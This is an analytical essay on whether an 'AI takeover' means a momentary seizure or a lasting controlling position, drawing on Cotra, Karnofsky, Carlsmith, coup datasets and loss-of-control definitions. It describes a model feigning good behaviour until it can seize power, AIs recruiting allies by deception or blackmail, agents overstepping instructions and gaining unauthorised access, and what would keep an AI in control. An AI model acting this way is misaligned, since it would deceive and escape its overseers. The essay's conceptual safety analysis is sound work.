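# What counts as an AI takeover: a single act of seizing control or a lasting position of control

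## What do people mean by an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence systems, instead of people, come to decide what happens in the world. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the worry to at least 1951, when Alan Turing raised the prospect of thinking machines that would outstrip "our feeble powers" and "take control". Researchers now use the term "AI takeover" in forecasts and risk arguments, often defining it in only a few words.

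Suppose an AI system gains command of every major computer network and weapon system on Earth, and for one hour nobody can override it. Then a countermeasure ends its control, and the same people are in charge as before. Did the AI take over the world?

If an AI controlled the world's machines for an hour and then lost them, careful readers could disagree about whether that was a takeover. One might say it was, because the AI could stop any army and silence any government during that hour, and historians do describe generals as taking power even when they lost it the next day. Another might say it wasn't, because historians call a coup that collapses within an hour a failed coup. A third may doubt that the AI ever controlled the world, since it could have destroyed a city but could hardly have brought in a harvest or collected a tax. All three can agree about what happened in that hour and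 still disagree about what "AI takeover" means.

People disagree in much the same way about what taking over the world means when no AI is involved. In a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, *What do you imagine when you imagine taking over the world*, one contributor described authority over the whole world under humanlike constraints, like Napoleon's control over the French Empire at its height. Another set a much higher bar, "What you want to happen, happens," which would rule out most of the troubles a real ruler has.

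*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting goals and achieving them, which doesn't require control *over* any particular thing. By that account, whether an AI that holds power for only an hour has control seems to depend on its goal. An hour could give it all the control it needs to fire one missile, but would get it almost nowhere if it wanted to run the planet's industry for a century.

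### Attempt, seizure, position, ability

Part of the trouble is that "takeover" can name four different things.

A takeover attempt is a course of action that an AI chooses partly because it expects the action to lead to control over the world. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for success at a wide range of tasks. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. Alex behaves well while humans are watching closely, gains power as their control weakens, and attempts a takeover when it expects to succeed. If humans stopped the attempt in time, Magma would probably give Alex a large negative reward, which Cotra thinks would push Alex to be more patient and calculating. There could therefore be several takeover attempts without any AI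 ever gaining control.

A seizure is the event in which an AI first gains overriding control, however briefly. The one-hour case contains a seizure if command of all the networks and weapons amounts to overriding control. It doesn't have to involve an attempt, since a botched software update might have given the AI command without the AI planning it.

An AI has a controlling position if it can keep deciding what happens even when people oppose it. Readers who would not call an hour of control a takeover probably think a takeover requires such a position. An AI might also reach one without seizing control, if people hand it one decision after another.

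Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, is only about AIs' ability to seize control. He argues that an attack by AIs could succeed and sets aside whether they would attack, so his claim could be true even if they never tried. His argument does not depend on AI being much smarter than people. He estimates that whoever built the first AI with roughly human skills could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies to rent servers for them, and develop weapons.

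### Terms for motive and power

Most takeover arguments also use a few terms for an AI's goals and capabilities. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* records a different usage among people who worry about takeover, who call a system misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. A dictator's obedient AI is aligned to the dictator under the first definition, but most of us would consider it misaligned under the second. Misalignment in either sense does not amount to a takeover because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, safety measures might still keep an unaligned system under control.

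Power-seeking is the tendency to acquire resources, preserve oneself and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. It varies in scale, and the extreme case is an attempt to take over the whole world.

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the ability to disempower all humans, whether or not one uses it. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it more strongly, as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The page adds that the advantage depends on the situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, because a dominant power may have to be safe from present and future attacks.

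Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to shape what happens to them, regardless of who or what gains it. A human tyrant could cause it, and so could gradual changes that leave nobody in charge.

### How the definitions differ

Anyone who defines AI takeover has to specify, at least implicitly, who gains control, what they control, how they gain it, and how long they keep it.

Much of the current usage goes back to three writers. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover scenario, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, written for a reading group, sets it out in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and its intelligence rises sharply. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it carries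 out its plan openly, perhaps killing the humans first to remove opposition.

Cotra describes a full-blown takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Karnofsky prefers the word "defeat", meaning that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us.

Later writers have kept parts of this and changed others. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describe the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into camps, one of which expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. The paper's 2025 preprint quotes Karnofsky's "defeat" sentence in a footnote.

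| Definition or scenario | Who gains control | Control of what | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's scenario (2014), after *Superintelligence 8* | One self-improving AI | The world | Secret preparation, then open action, perhaps with the killing of all humans |
| Karnofsky on "defeat" (2022) | AI systems that coordinate with one another | All humans, whom the AIs kill, enslave or contain | Superior numbers, resources and weapons |
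| Cotra (2022) | Misaligned AI; in her story, copies of one model | Humanity, and the AI's own time and rewards | An uprising or coup, violent or not |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | Misaligned AI | Humanity | Overpowering, by no particular route |
| Amadori and colleagues (2026) on loss of control | One superintelligence, or many AI systems | The AI itself, and with it humanity's future | A sudden hostile takeover, or control that people gradually cede |

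Definitions of AI takeover seem to agree on who gains control, except when a human controls the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate risk from AI takeover. Under their scheme, a general who ruled the world through an obedient AI would have disempowered everyone else, but this would not count as an AI takeover.

Karnofsky says that by "defeat" he does not mean subtle manipulation. This excludes manipulation only as an end state, since he lists it, along with deception and blackmail, among the ways AIs could recruit human allies. Amadori and colleagues use "takeover" only for the sudden and hostile route. They say that humans cede control when AI systems replace people step by step across the economy and politics, although the outcome may be just as bad.

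A single paper can also use the term in more than one sense. Read literally, MacAskill and Moorhouse's short wording requires only misalignment and ability, so a takeover could occur without any AI acting. A fuller passage of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does describe an act, in which AI systems that may prefer a world where they are fully in control choose to disempower the humans trying to control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse presumably mean the ability and the act as parts of one story, and few readers would be confused in context. But someone who uses the short wording alone as a definition would count a takeover before any AI had taken control.

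None of these writers discusses an AI that controls the world for only an hour, so whether that counts as a takeover has to be inferred from their wording. The short phrase in MacAskill and Moorhouse covers this case, provided the AI is misaligned, because it could overpower humanity for that hour. Karnofsky's "defeat" covers it only if an hour under threat of force counts as forcible containment. "Permanent disempowerment", the milder of the two outcomes in Amadori and colleagues, clearly does not cover it. The answer depends largely on how long control must last, which these writers mostly indicate only with an adverb.

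### Where arguments slip

An argument can go wrong if it shifts between the two senses of "takeover". An invented but recognisable example runs: future AIs will be able to overpower humanity; some of them will be misaligned; so an AI takeover is likely; so humanity will lose its future for good. The premises cover only ability and motive, but the conclusion requires lasting control. For it to follow, an AI would also have to try to seize control, succeed, and keep it. Each of those steps could fail, and using "takeover" for all three makes them easy to miss.

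Karnofsky first argued that AIs could defeat humanity, then wrote a separate essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, arguing that they might end up directed toward doing so. He does think that the ability alone is reason to worry, since we do not keep many things around that could end civilization if they "tried". This seems right as a case for caution, and it requires no view on what would happen after AIs seized control, but it does not by itself show how likely a seizure is.

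Cotra, by contrast, assumes that AI will be able to take over and argues that it will have a motive to. In her scenario, companies keep advancing their models past the point at which the models could defeat all of humanity. She also assumes that her training method scales to very capable systems and that companies take only basic precautions against takeover. Given these assumptions, she concludes that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over. That conclusion depends partly on Alex, the model in her scenario, judging its own chances well.

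Objections are limited in the same way. Grace's summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer and a man to the gap between a man and a mouse. Davis asked what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. If Davis is right, the claim that an AI would be able to take over is much weaker, but an AI might still try and fail.

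Evidence, too, may bear on one sense of takeover but not another. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Some of the properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, bear mainly on whether an AI would attempt a takeover. Persuasion and autonomous replication bear more on whether it could succeed. None of the eight directly concerns keeping control afterwards.

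Even published probabilities can cover different events. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of expert estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The list gives 50% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. But Amodei's figure includes intentional misuse by people, so the two estimates partly cover harm from different sources.

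Legislators face a harder version of the problem because they cannot easily revise a definition once it is in force. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already names loss of control, a concept closely related to takeover, as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, warns of rules whose key term poorly matches what the lawmaker cares about. In the 1990s the United States set its export threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade. A rule that defined AI takeover as a lasting position of control would apply too late, only once an AI was able to ignore it. Defining takeover by ability instead would cover systems that have never attempted one, though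 a cautious legislator may want that.

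## Is a takeover an act or a position?

People who disagree about whether an AI took over the world in its one hour of control mostly disagree about what kind of thing a takeover is. On the act view, a takeover is the event of an AI seizing overriding control, regardless of what happens afterward. On the position view, an AI has taken over only if it ends up able to keep deciding what happens, and a seizure that leads to nothing more is a failed takeover. Hardly anyone who writes about AI has defended either view by name, so readers have to infer both from definitions written for other purposes. Political scientists who study coups have answered a very similar question in more detail.

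### The case for the act view

A seizure of control has a date, a perpetrator and victims, much as a hostage-taking does. A gunman who holds a family for an hour before the police free them is still guilty of taking hostages. An AI that commanded all the world's weapons for an hour would have done something similar on a far larger scale. The end of its control would not bring back anyone it had killed or erase any copies it had made of secrets.

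Some people go further and count the loss of control itself as a harm. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method for analysing industrial accidents. They credit Gomez with the view that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm worth preventing regardless of its consequences. More commonly, they say, writers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. If Gomez is right, an hour under an AI's command is bad in the way false imprisonment is, even if the prisoner is released unhurt. But the act view seems to need a broader kind of harm than psychological harm. If the AI took control in secret and nobody ever noticed, nobody would have suffered psychologically, but people would still have spent an hour under its control.

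The act view also suits anyone who has to respond to a takeover. A government that has just lost command of its missiles needs a word for the event before it knows how long the loss will last.

It is less clear how sharp such an event would be. A defender of the act view might hope that an AI takeover would resemble a coup, which Welch, an early writer on coups, described in 1970 as "a sharp, clear event, easy to date". Powell and Thyne (2011) quote him in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and find him too optimistic. They investigated 1,259 alleged coups from earlier datasets and found two or more sources that agreed on the exact date and outcome for only 377. Many of the others were not coups by their definition, including 167 cases in which nobody had openly challenged the leader and 153 that were insurgent fighting. Welch had only successful coups in mind, which are easier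 to spot because a new leader takes office, but these look sharp partly because observers already know how they ended.

### The case for the position view

A passenger who grabs the steering wheel for two seconds before the driver pushes him off affects where the car goes, but few of us would say he controlled it. Control seems to involve being able to keep getting one's way when others resist, so an AI that loses everything the first time it meets serious resistance may never have had control.

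The one-hour case is hard partly because it leaves open whether people could have ended the AI's control sooner. They ended it with a countermeasure. If they had the countermeasure from the start and took an hour to use it, the AI had only a head start. If they found it by luck just before the hour was up, there is a stronger case that the AI controlled the world until then. Both versions last an hour and would look much the same to someone living through them. On the position view, then, whether the AI had control can't depend only on how long it lasted. It also depends on what would have happened if people had resisted sooner or in other ways.

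Without a time limit, this argument implies that no past ruler ever really had control, because all of them eventually lost power. A defender of the position view has to say how soon a collapse must come to show that the control was never real, and the steering wheel argument doesn't specify this.

What people fear about a takeover gives more support to the position view. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-premise argument about what might happen by 2070. It will become possible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks. There will be strong incentives to build them. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek "to gain and maintain power" in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that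 cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith takes to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

An AI that held control for an hour could easily cause $1 trillion of damage, which would satisfy the fourth premise, but it would not satisfy the fifth if the same people were back in charge afterwards. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability that all the premises hold, about 5% in 2021 and over 10% a year later, therefore excludes such brief seizures, however destructive.

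Carlsmith includes "permanently" because his sixth premise requires it, not as part of a definition of a takeover. He does not deny that a temporary disempowerment would be a takeover. He also allows the power-seeking to add up across many systems, so his premises could all be true without any single seizure of control that one could date.

The argument from stakes also has a gap. An AI that held control for only an hour could use that time to release a pathogen that kills everyone a month later. The argument therefore strictly supports caring about how long the *effects* last, and they can last even if the AI doesn't stay in control.

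Carlsmith gives a reason to think that staying in control matters separately from seizing it. He contrasts a power-seeking AI with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup, whereas an AI that still holds power can work against every attempt at repair. If that is right, lasting control prevents people from recovering from the takeover's other harms.

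### What definitions require about recovery

Several prominent definitions of loss of control set no minimum duration. Loss of control is not quite the same as a takeover because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out, an AI could cause enough disruption for humans to lose control without gaining any itself. But a takeover would normally involve humans losing control, so these definitions at least indicate how policymakers treat a brief loss.

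The EU's Code of Practice covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A loss that lasted a minute would fit either wording. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Apollo Research's "Loss of Control Playbook", Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that the Code, read literally, already covers everyday accidents. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the drafters meant the Code to cover such accidents, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU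 market.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition. Stix and colleagues quote it as requiring AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

These two wordings can give different results for the same hour. Suppose nobody can see any way to stop the AI for fifty-nine minutes, and then an engineer finds a switch that stops it without any losses. By the 2025 wording, there seems to have been a loss of control until the engineer found the switch, because there was no clear path back before then. By the 2026 wording there was no loss of control, because people could regain it easily. Now suppose instead that people could stop the AI only by destroying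 half of the world's data centres, and that they did so within the hour. That would be a loss of control by the 2026 wording, although the AI was in control for no longer than in the first case. Stix and colleagues had noticed that the 2025 wording left it unclear whether control counts as lost when people can regain it only with great difficulty and heavy losses, and the 2026 wording makes clear that it does.

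Both editions use difficulty of recovery, not time, as their measure, and this is closer to the position view than to the act view. The list in *International AI Safety Report 2026* of what an AI would need to cause a loss of control is also closer to the position view. It includes the ability to evade attempts to regain control and to keep operating when people try to shut it down. An AI that could seize control but couldn't defend it would lack some of the abilities on that list.

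### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues try to replace a yes-or-no definition with degrees by placing loss-of-control events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the AI from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set going. They compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again.

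So an AI can score high for persistence without staying in control for long. The AI that releases a pathogen and then loses power would score low on the first part and high on the second.

They derive three grades from these axes. "Deviation" covers events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain, like the wiped database. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They count only the last two as real loss of control.

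A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost. Eight of these counted as Bounded and four, all of them extinctions, as Strict. The estimated cost of each was at least $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted threshold the US government set in 2011 for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. One Bounded scenario describes a seizure of control that ends. An AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which severely slows hospitals and ports. Humans take the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and a slow recovery follows.

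The grades seem useful for this reason, since they leave room for a disaster in which an AI holds control for a while and people get it back. The measurements behind them are weaker. Stix and colleagues estimate both axes from economic cost, and because they couldn't find separate figures for persistence, they use the same estimate twice. Each scenario therefore gets one score for both. The scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 at 0 to $550 trillion at 100:

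score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Suppose that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and that an AI halts all of it for one hour. The loss is about $11.4 billion, which gives a score of 68 for severity and 68 for persistence. Now suppose that another AI quietly costs the world $1.14 billion a year for ten years. The total loss is the same, so this case gets the same two scores and the same point on the graph, although it lasts more than eighty thousand times as long.

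Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a note that severity and persistence need not match in economic terms. They think the two are close enough for the 12 scenarios they plotted, and they invite better measures. That may be fair for those scenarios, but their method can't identify cases in which the harm is huge and the control is brief, which are the cases that separate the act view from the position view.

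They also exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain. When most readers hear "takeover", they probably picture a future in which people live on under an AI that nobody can remove. The description of Strict loss of control might include such a future, since it would be permanent and could destroy humanity's long-term potential, but none of the 12 plotted scenarios is of this kind. There is also some confusion about the middle grade, Bounded loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues summarise as high in severity and low in persistence, whereas Stix and colleagues describe it as difficult to contain.

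### How coup researchers drew the line

Powell and Thyne wanted to list every coup in the world since 1950 and needed a rule for which ones had succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days.

Some coups are easy to classify because the government puts them down at once, but others are harder. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. If a coup succeeds as soon as the leader loses power, theirs succeeded. Powell and Thyne think it would be difficult to call it a success overall, and it counts as a failure under the seven-day rule.

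The rule exists so that different researchers, working mostly from news reports, will classify the same event in the same way. Powell and Thyne took it from earlier scholars, many of whom had followed Thompson's 1973 work, and they admit that it is "somewhat arbitrary". They say a rival test from O'Kane, under which a coup succeeds if the conspirators install a government of their own choosing, would be stronger in theory.

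They reject O'Kane's test because it assumes that plotters want to govern, when some may only want to change the system or remove a leader. In 2005 the military in Mauritania helped to bring down the Taya regime, and the coup's leaders barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed. The leaders had not installed a government of their own choosing, so judging their success by O'Kane's standard would require knowing what they had really wanted. That is hard to establish because coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy and freedom. A test that counts days can be applied without knowing their aims.

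The same difficulty would arise with an AI, and might be worse. An AI might seize control only to cancel its own shutdown, with no wish to govern anything, or it might hand control back once it had done what it wanted. Whether it succeeded would depend on its goal, and people might have little evidence of that goal besides the AI's own word. A rule based on how long control lasts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the AI's goal.

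The seven-day cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A junta that falls after six days and twenty-three hours has achieved about as much as one that falls an hour later, yet the rule classifies them differently. Any cutoff on a continuous quantity separates some nearly identical cases. It can still be useful, as a voting age of 18 is even though nobody matures overnight. If most coups either collapse within days or last for months, a cutoff of five or ten days would classify nearly all of them the same way as a cutoff of seven.

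We don't know whether anything similar holds for AI takeovers, because there haven't been any. Seven days is presumably a reasonable guess at how long it takes for loyal troops to fight back or for officials to pick a side. People could need much longer to organise against an AI in control of the world's networks. Coup plotters also aim at an existing office that comes with an army and a tax system, while there is no office of world ruler for an AI to occupy. So a stated minimum time looks like a good idea, but it would be hard to justify using seven days for AI takeovers.

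Coup datasets also record the act and its outcome separately, a practice that is easier to carry over to AI. Powell and Thyne's data include both failed and successful coups, with a separate code for each. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 are realised coups, 408 are attempts and 281 are conspiracies. A researcher who disagrees with the seven-day rule can still use the data, because coups that count as failed under the rule are still included. In the updated version of their dataset, Powell and Thyne also count a coup as successful if the perpetrators "or their agents" control power for the week. This would be useful for AI, since an AI might rule through a human figurehead or pass control to another system.

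### Grading the cases

The first four cases in the table are hypothetical. In each, an AI commands every major network and weapon on Earth, and the cases differ only in how long that command lasts. The last case is real and much smaller. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Case | Act view | Position view | Seven-day rule, if borrowed for AI | Grade on Stix and colleagues' scale |
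|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world, for one hour | Takeover | Failed takeover | Failure | Probably Bounded, if people struggled to end it |
| The world, for one week | Takeover | Doubtful | Success, just barely | Bounded |
| The world, for ten years | Takeover | Takeover | Success | Bounded, if humanity recovers |
| The world, for good | Takeover | Takeover | Success | Strict if humans die out; less clear if they live on |
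| Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | At most a small seizure | No lasting position | Failure | Deviation, unless the damage was very large |

The ten-year case is a serious problem for any definition that requires a takeover to be permanent. People would have grown up under the AI's rule, and some would have died before it ended. It would be strange to tell the survivors that no takeover had occurred because the AI eventually lost. Yet Carlsmith's fifth premise would be false in this case, because his argument requires the disempowerment to be permanent, while the ordinary word "takeover" does not.

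A definition that requires permanent control also has a problem, because nobody could ever confirm that the control was permanent. An AI might still lose power later, however long it had ruled. The exception is human extinction, which would leave nobody to apply the definition.

The one-week case gets the least stable answers. A defender of the position view would want to know why the AI's control ended. If people spent the week building a countermeasure that was always going to work, the AI's position was weak from the start. If a freak solar storm ended its control, the position may have been strong.

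Scope has to be judged separately from duration, because ruling for longer doesn't make up for ruling a smaller territory. An AI that ruled one medium-sized country for ten years would have a lasting position, and the people there would have good reason to call it a takeover of their country, but it would not have taken over the world.

The Hugging Face incident was not a takeover in either sense, because it was an unauthorised seizure of something small that did not last. Even "seizure" may be too strong a word. If the company's staff could have shut the affected machines down at any moment, the agents had access without overriding control. Had they stayed in those systems for ten years, they would have had a lasting foothold in one company but still no control over the world. Nor was the incident a takeover attempt, unless the agents broke in as a step towards controlling the world. It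 still matters because it is evidence that AI agents can carry out small unauthorised seizures, and Stix and colleagues suggest that some contained incidents may be early warnings of worse ones.

### A seizure that begins something lasting

A natural compromise is to use "takeover" for a seizure that begins a stable controlling position. This keeps the most attractive part of each view. A takeover still has a date and a perpetrator, because it starts with a seizure, but the seizure counts only if stable control follows. This definition includes the ten-year case and excludes the Hugging Face incident. It probably also excludes the one-hour case, although that depends on why the control ended.

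We already describe other events by what they later led to. If a man is shot on Monday and dies on Friday, the shot on Monday was fatal, though on Tuesday his doctors may not have known it. Similarly, people could look back after some years and say that an AI had taken over on a particular morning, though that morning they could have said only that it had seized control.

How the compromise works depends on what "stable" means. It could mean that the AI actually kept control for some length of time. Then whether a takeover happened this morning depends on later events, and an AI that ruled for ten years by sheer luck took over just as much as one that nobody could have dislodged. "Stable" could also mean that the AI's position would survive the challenges it was likely to face. Then whether a takeover happened is already settled this morning, even if nobody knows it yet. By that standard,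 an AI with an overwhelmingly strong position took over even if a solar storm destroyed it an hour later, and so, perhaps, did an AI that could have ruled for centuries but chose to hand control back. But the AI that ruled for ten years by luck did not take over, which is hard to accept.

The second meaning seems better despite that result, because it explains what was missing in the weaker version of the one-hour case, where people had the countermeasure all along. But both meanings still require an arbitrary line. We have to say how long a position must last, or be able to last, and a year is no more natural a choice than a decade. Following Powell and Thyne's example, we could state the length we chose and record the cases that fall short.

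The compromise also excludes any AI that never seizes control. If people gradually put an AI in charge, it could hold the same position as one that seized control, yet the definition would not count this as a takeover. Some readers will see that as a reason to reject the definition, while others will think such a future deserves a different name.

The most obvious practical problem with defining a takeover as lasting control is that, for a legislator, the definition applies too late, possibly after prevention has stopped being feasible. Keeping "seizure" as a separate term helps, since a government can respond to a seizure without knowing whether it will turn out to be a takeover. But the separate term doesn't help if people can't tell when the seizure happened. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to pinpoint when control was lost.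 For example, an AI that gained access to one network after another over several months might reach overriding control without anyone noticing.

Still, people would not always have to wait to judge whether an AI's position was stable. An engineer can predict that a bridge will stand for fifty years because she knows what it is made of and what loads it will carry. Someone who knew which rivals might challenge an AI, how it got its electricity and who could repair its hardware could make a similar judgement in the first week. That judgement would be much less certain, because engineers have seen many bridges and nobody has seen an AI control the world.

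## What would keep an AI in control after it seized it?

An AI that had just seized control could lose it in many ways. People might cut off its electricity, a rival AI might outmanoeuvre it, or its own copies might turn against it. Whether its position was stable would depend on how likely these threats were and how well the AI could deal with them.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and someone who wins the lottery doesn't control the lottery, because they can't win it reliably. By this definition, an AI that ruled for ten years only by luck was never in control, even if everyone who lived under it thought it was.

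Control in this sense depends on the goal, so anyone who wants very little can easily have it. An AI that wanted a controlling position over the whole world would have a far more ambitious goal.

### Four conditions for staying in control

Chin and colleagues give four conditions that anyone in control must meet. They don't discuss an AI that has just seized control of the world, so the examples applying the conditions to that case are this report's own.

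The first condition for staying in control is the ability to set goals and revise them when they fail. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can change her route or book a later flight and still have her holiday. Similarly, an AI with an excellent plan for seizing power would still need new plans afterward, such as when a drought or a factory fire occurred. An AI clever enough to seize the world could probably make them. It would be harder to keep revising its lesser goals for years without its main goals slowly changing too.

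Second, the AI would need to keep sensing what was happening, deciding what to do and acting on its decisions. Unreliable information can contribute to a loss of control, as it did when Air France Flight 447 crashed after ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. An AI that ruled through computer networks would depend on cameras, meters and reports, and people who could never defeat it by force might still be able to feed it false information. It would also need people or robots to carry out its decisions, such as an order to repair a dam.

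The third condition, "requisite variety", comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It means having enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the system's surroundings. A heating system lacks it if it copes with ordinary winter nights but not with blizzards, or if it is powerful but measures the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues add that many small disturbances at once can overwhelm a system that could handle each of them easily. An AI that could defeat any army might therefore struggle with ten thousand acts of sabotage a day, spread over places where it had no robots.

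Finally, the parts of a system must have goals that fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to deliver the parcels, but their unrelated goals don't matter. An AI would have to rule the world through copies of itself, other AI systems and people, and any of them might want something different. Chin and colleagues point out that subordinates with more freedom can deal with more problems but also have more opportunity to work against whoever is in charge. If an AI let its copy in Brazil make its own decisions, the copy could respond faster to a blackout there, but it could also decide to keep control of Brazil for itself.

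Nobody meets these conditions perfectly, and Chin and colleagues conclude that no entity ever has "absolute control". A shepherd can move a herd without directing every sheep. Similarly, an AI could be in control of the world while some people hid from it or disobeyed it, as long as they couldn't stop it from getting its way on the things it cared about. This is another reason not to require that a stable position survive every imaginable challenge.

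### People, rivals and copies

Human resistance would probably be most dangerous to the AI early on, when people would still remember how the power stations and networks worked and many would still have access to them. Later generations might not resist at all. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues that a dictator with sufficiently advanced technology could choose the preferences of the AI systems he created, and probably those of newly born humans. He would not need to spy on his citizens if he knew they would never rebel. This would require a great deal of technology that nobody has, but an AI that stayed in control for long enough might develop it.

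Rival AIs could be harder to deal with, since they might match the ruling AI in speed and skill. A ruling AI with a large enough lead could stop others from catching up. But MacAskill also describes a world in which defending territory is much easier than attacking it, perhaps because groups have settled different star systems that nobody can take from them. Several AIs might each hold a secure position there, and none would control the whole.

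The AI could also have weaknesses that it didn't know about. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a worry that if a state won a race to build superintelligence, whoever controlled the AI could overthrow the government in a "snap coup", for example through a backdoor that an engineer had put into the system. An AI that ruled on its own behalf could have a backdoor too. If it ran the world through exact copies of itself, every copy would have the same one.

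A ruler who staffed his government with exact copies of himself might still have disloyal subordinates. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. I doubt it would, because Stalin wanted to be in charge himself, and each copy would presumably want the same for itself. The copies would also distrust one another, since Stalin trusted nobody.

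The example works better for an AI ruler whose goal isn't about itself. If an AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, its copies want the same thing and have no reason to care which of them gives the orders. They might still disagree about how to make paperclips, since they would have different information. So the risk of a split depends partly on whether the AI wants power for itself or wants something that any copy could bring about.

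### Whether AI could do without people

For now, AI depends on people to stay running, so killing them would be a poor way to keep control. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like ours would probably doom itself, because it would need electricity and people run the power plants.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on humans. Such a population is a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources.

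Cotra's milestone depends on what AIs are doing as well as what they can do. If AIs could run every power plant but people still did that work, the AIs might not be able to take it over in time after a plague. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. He and Cotra compared forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

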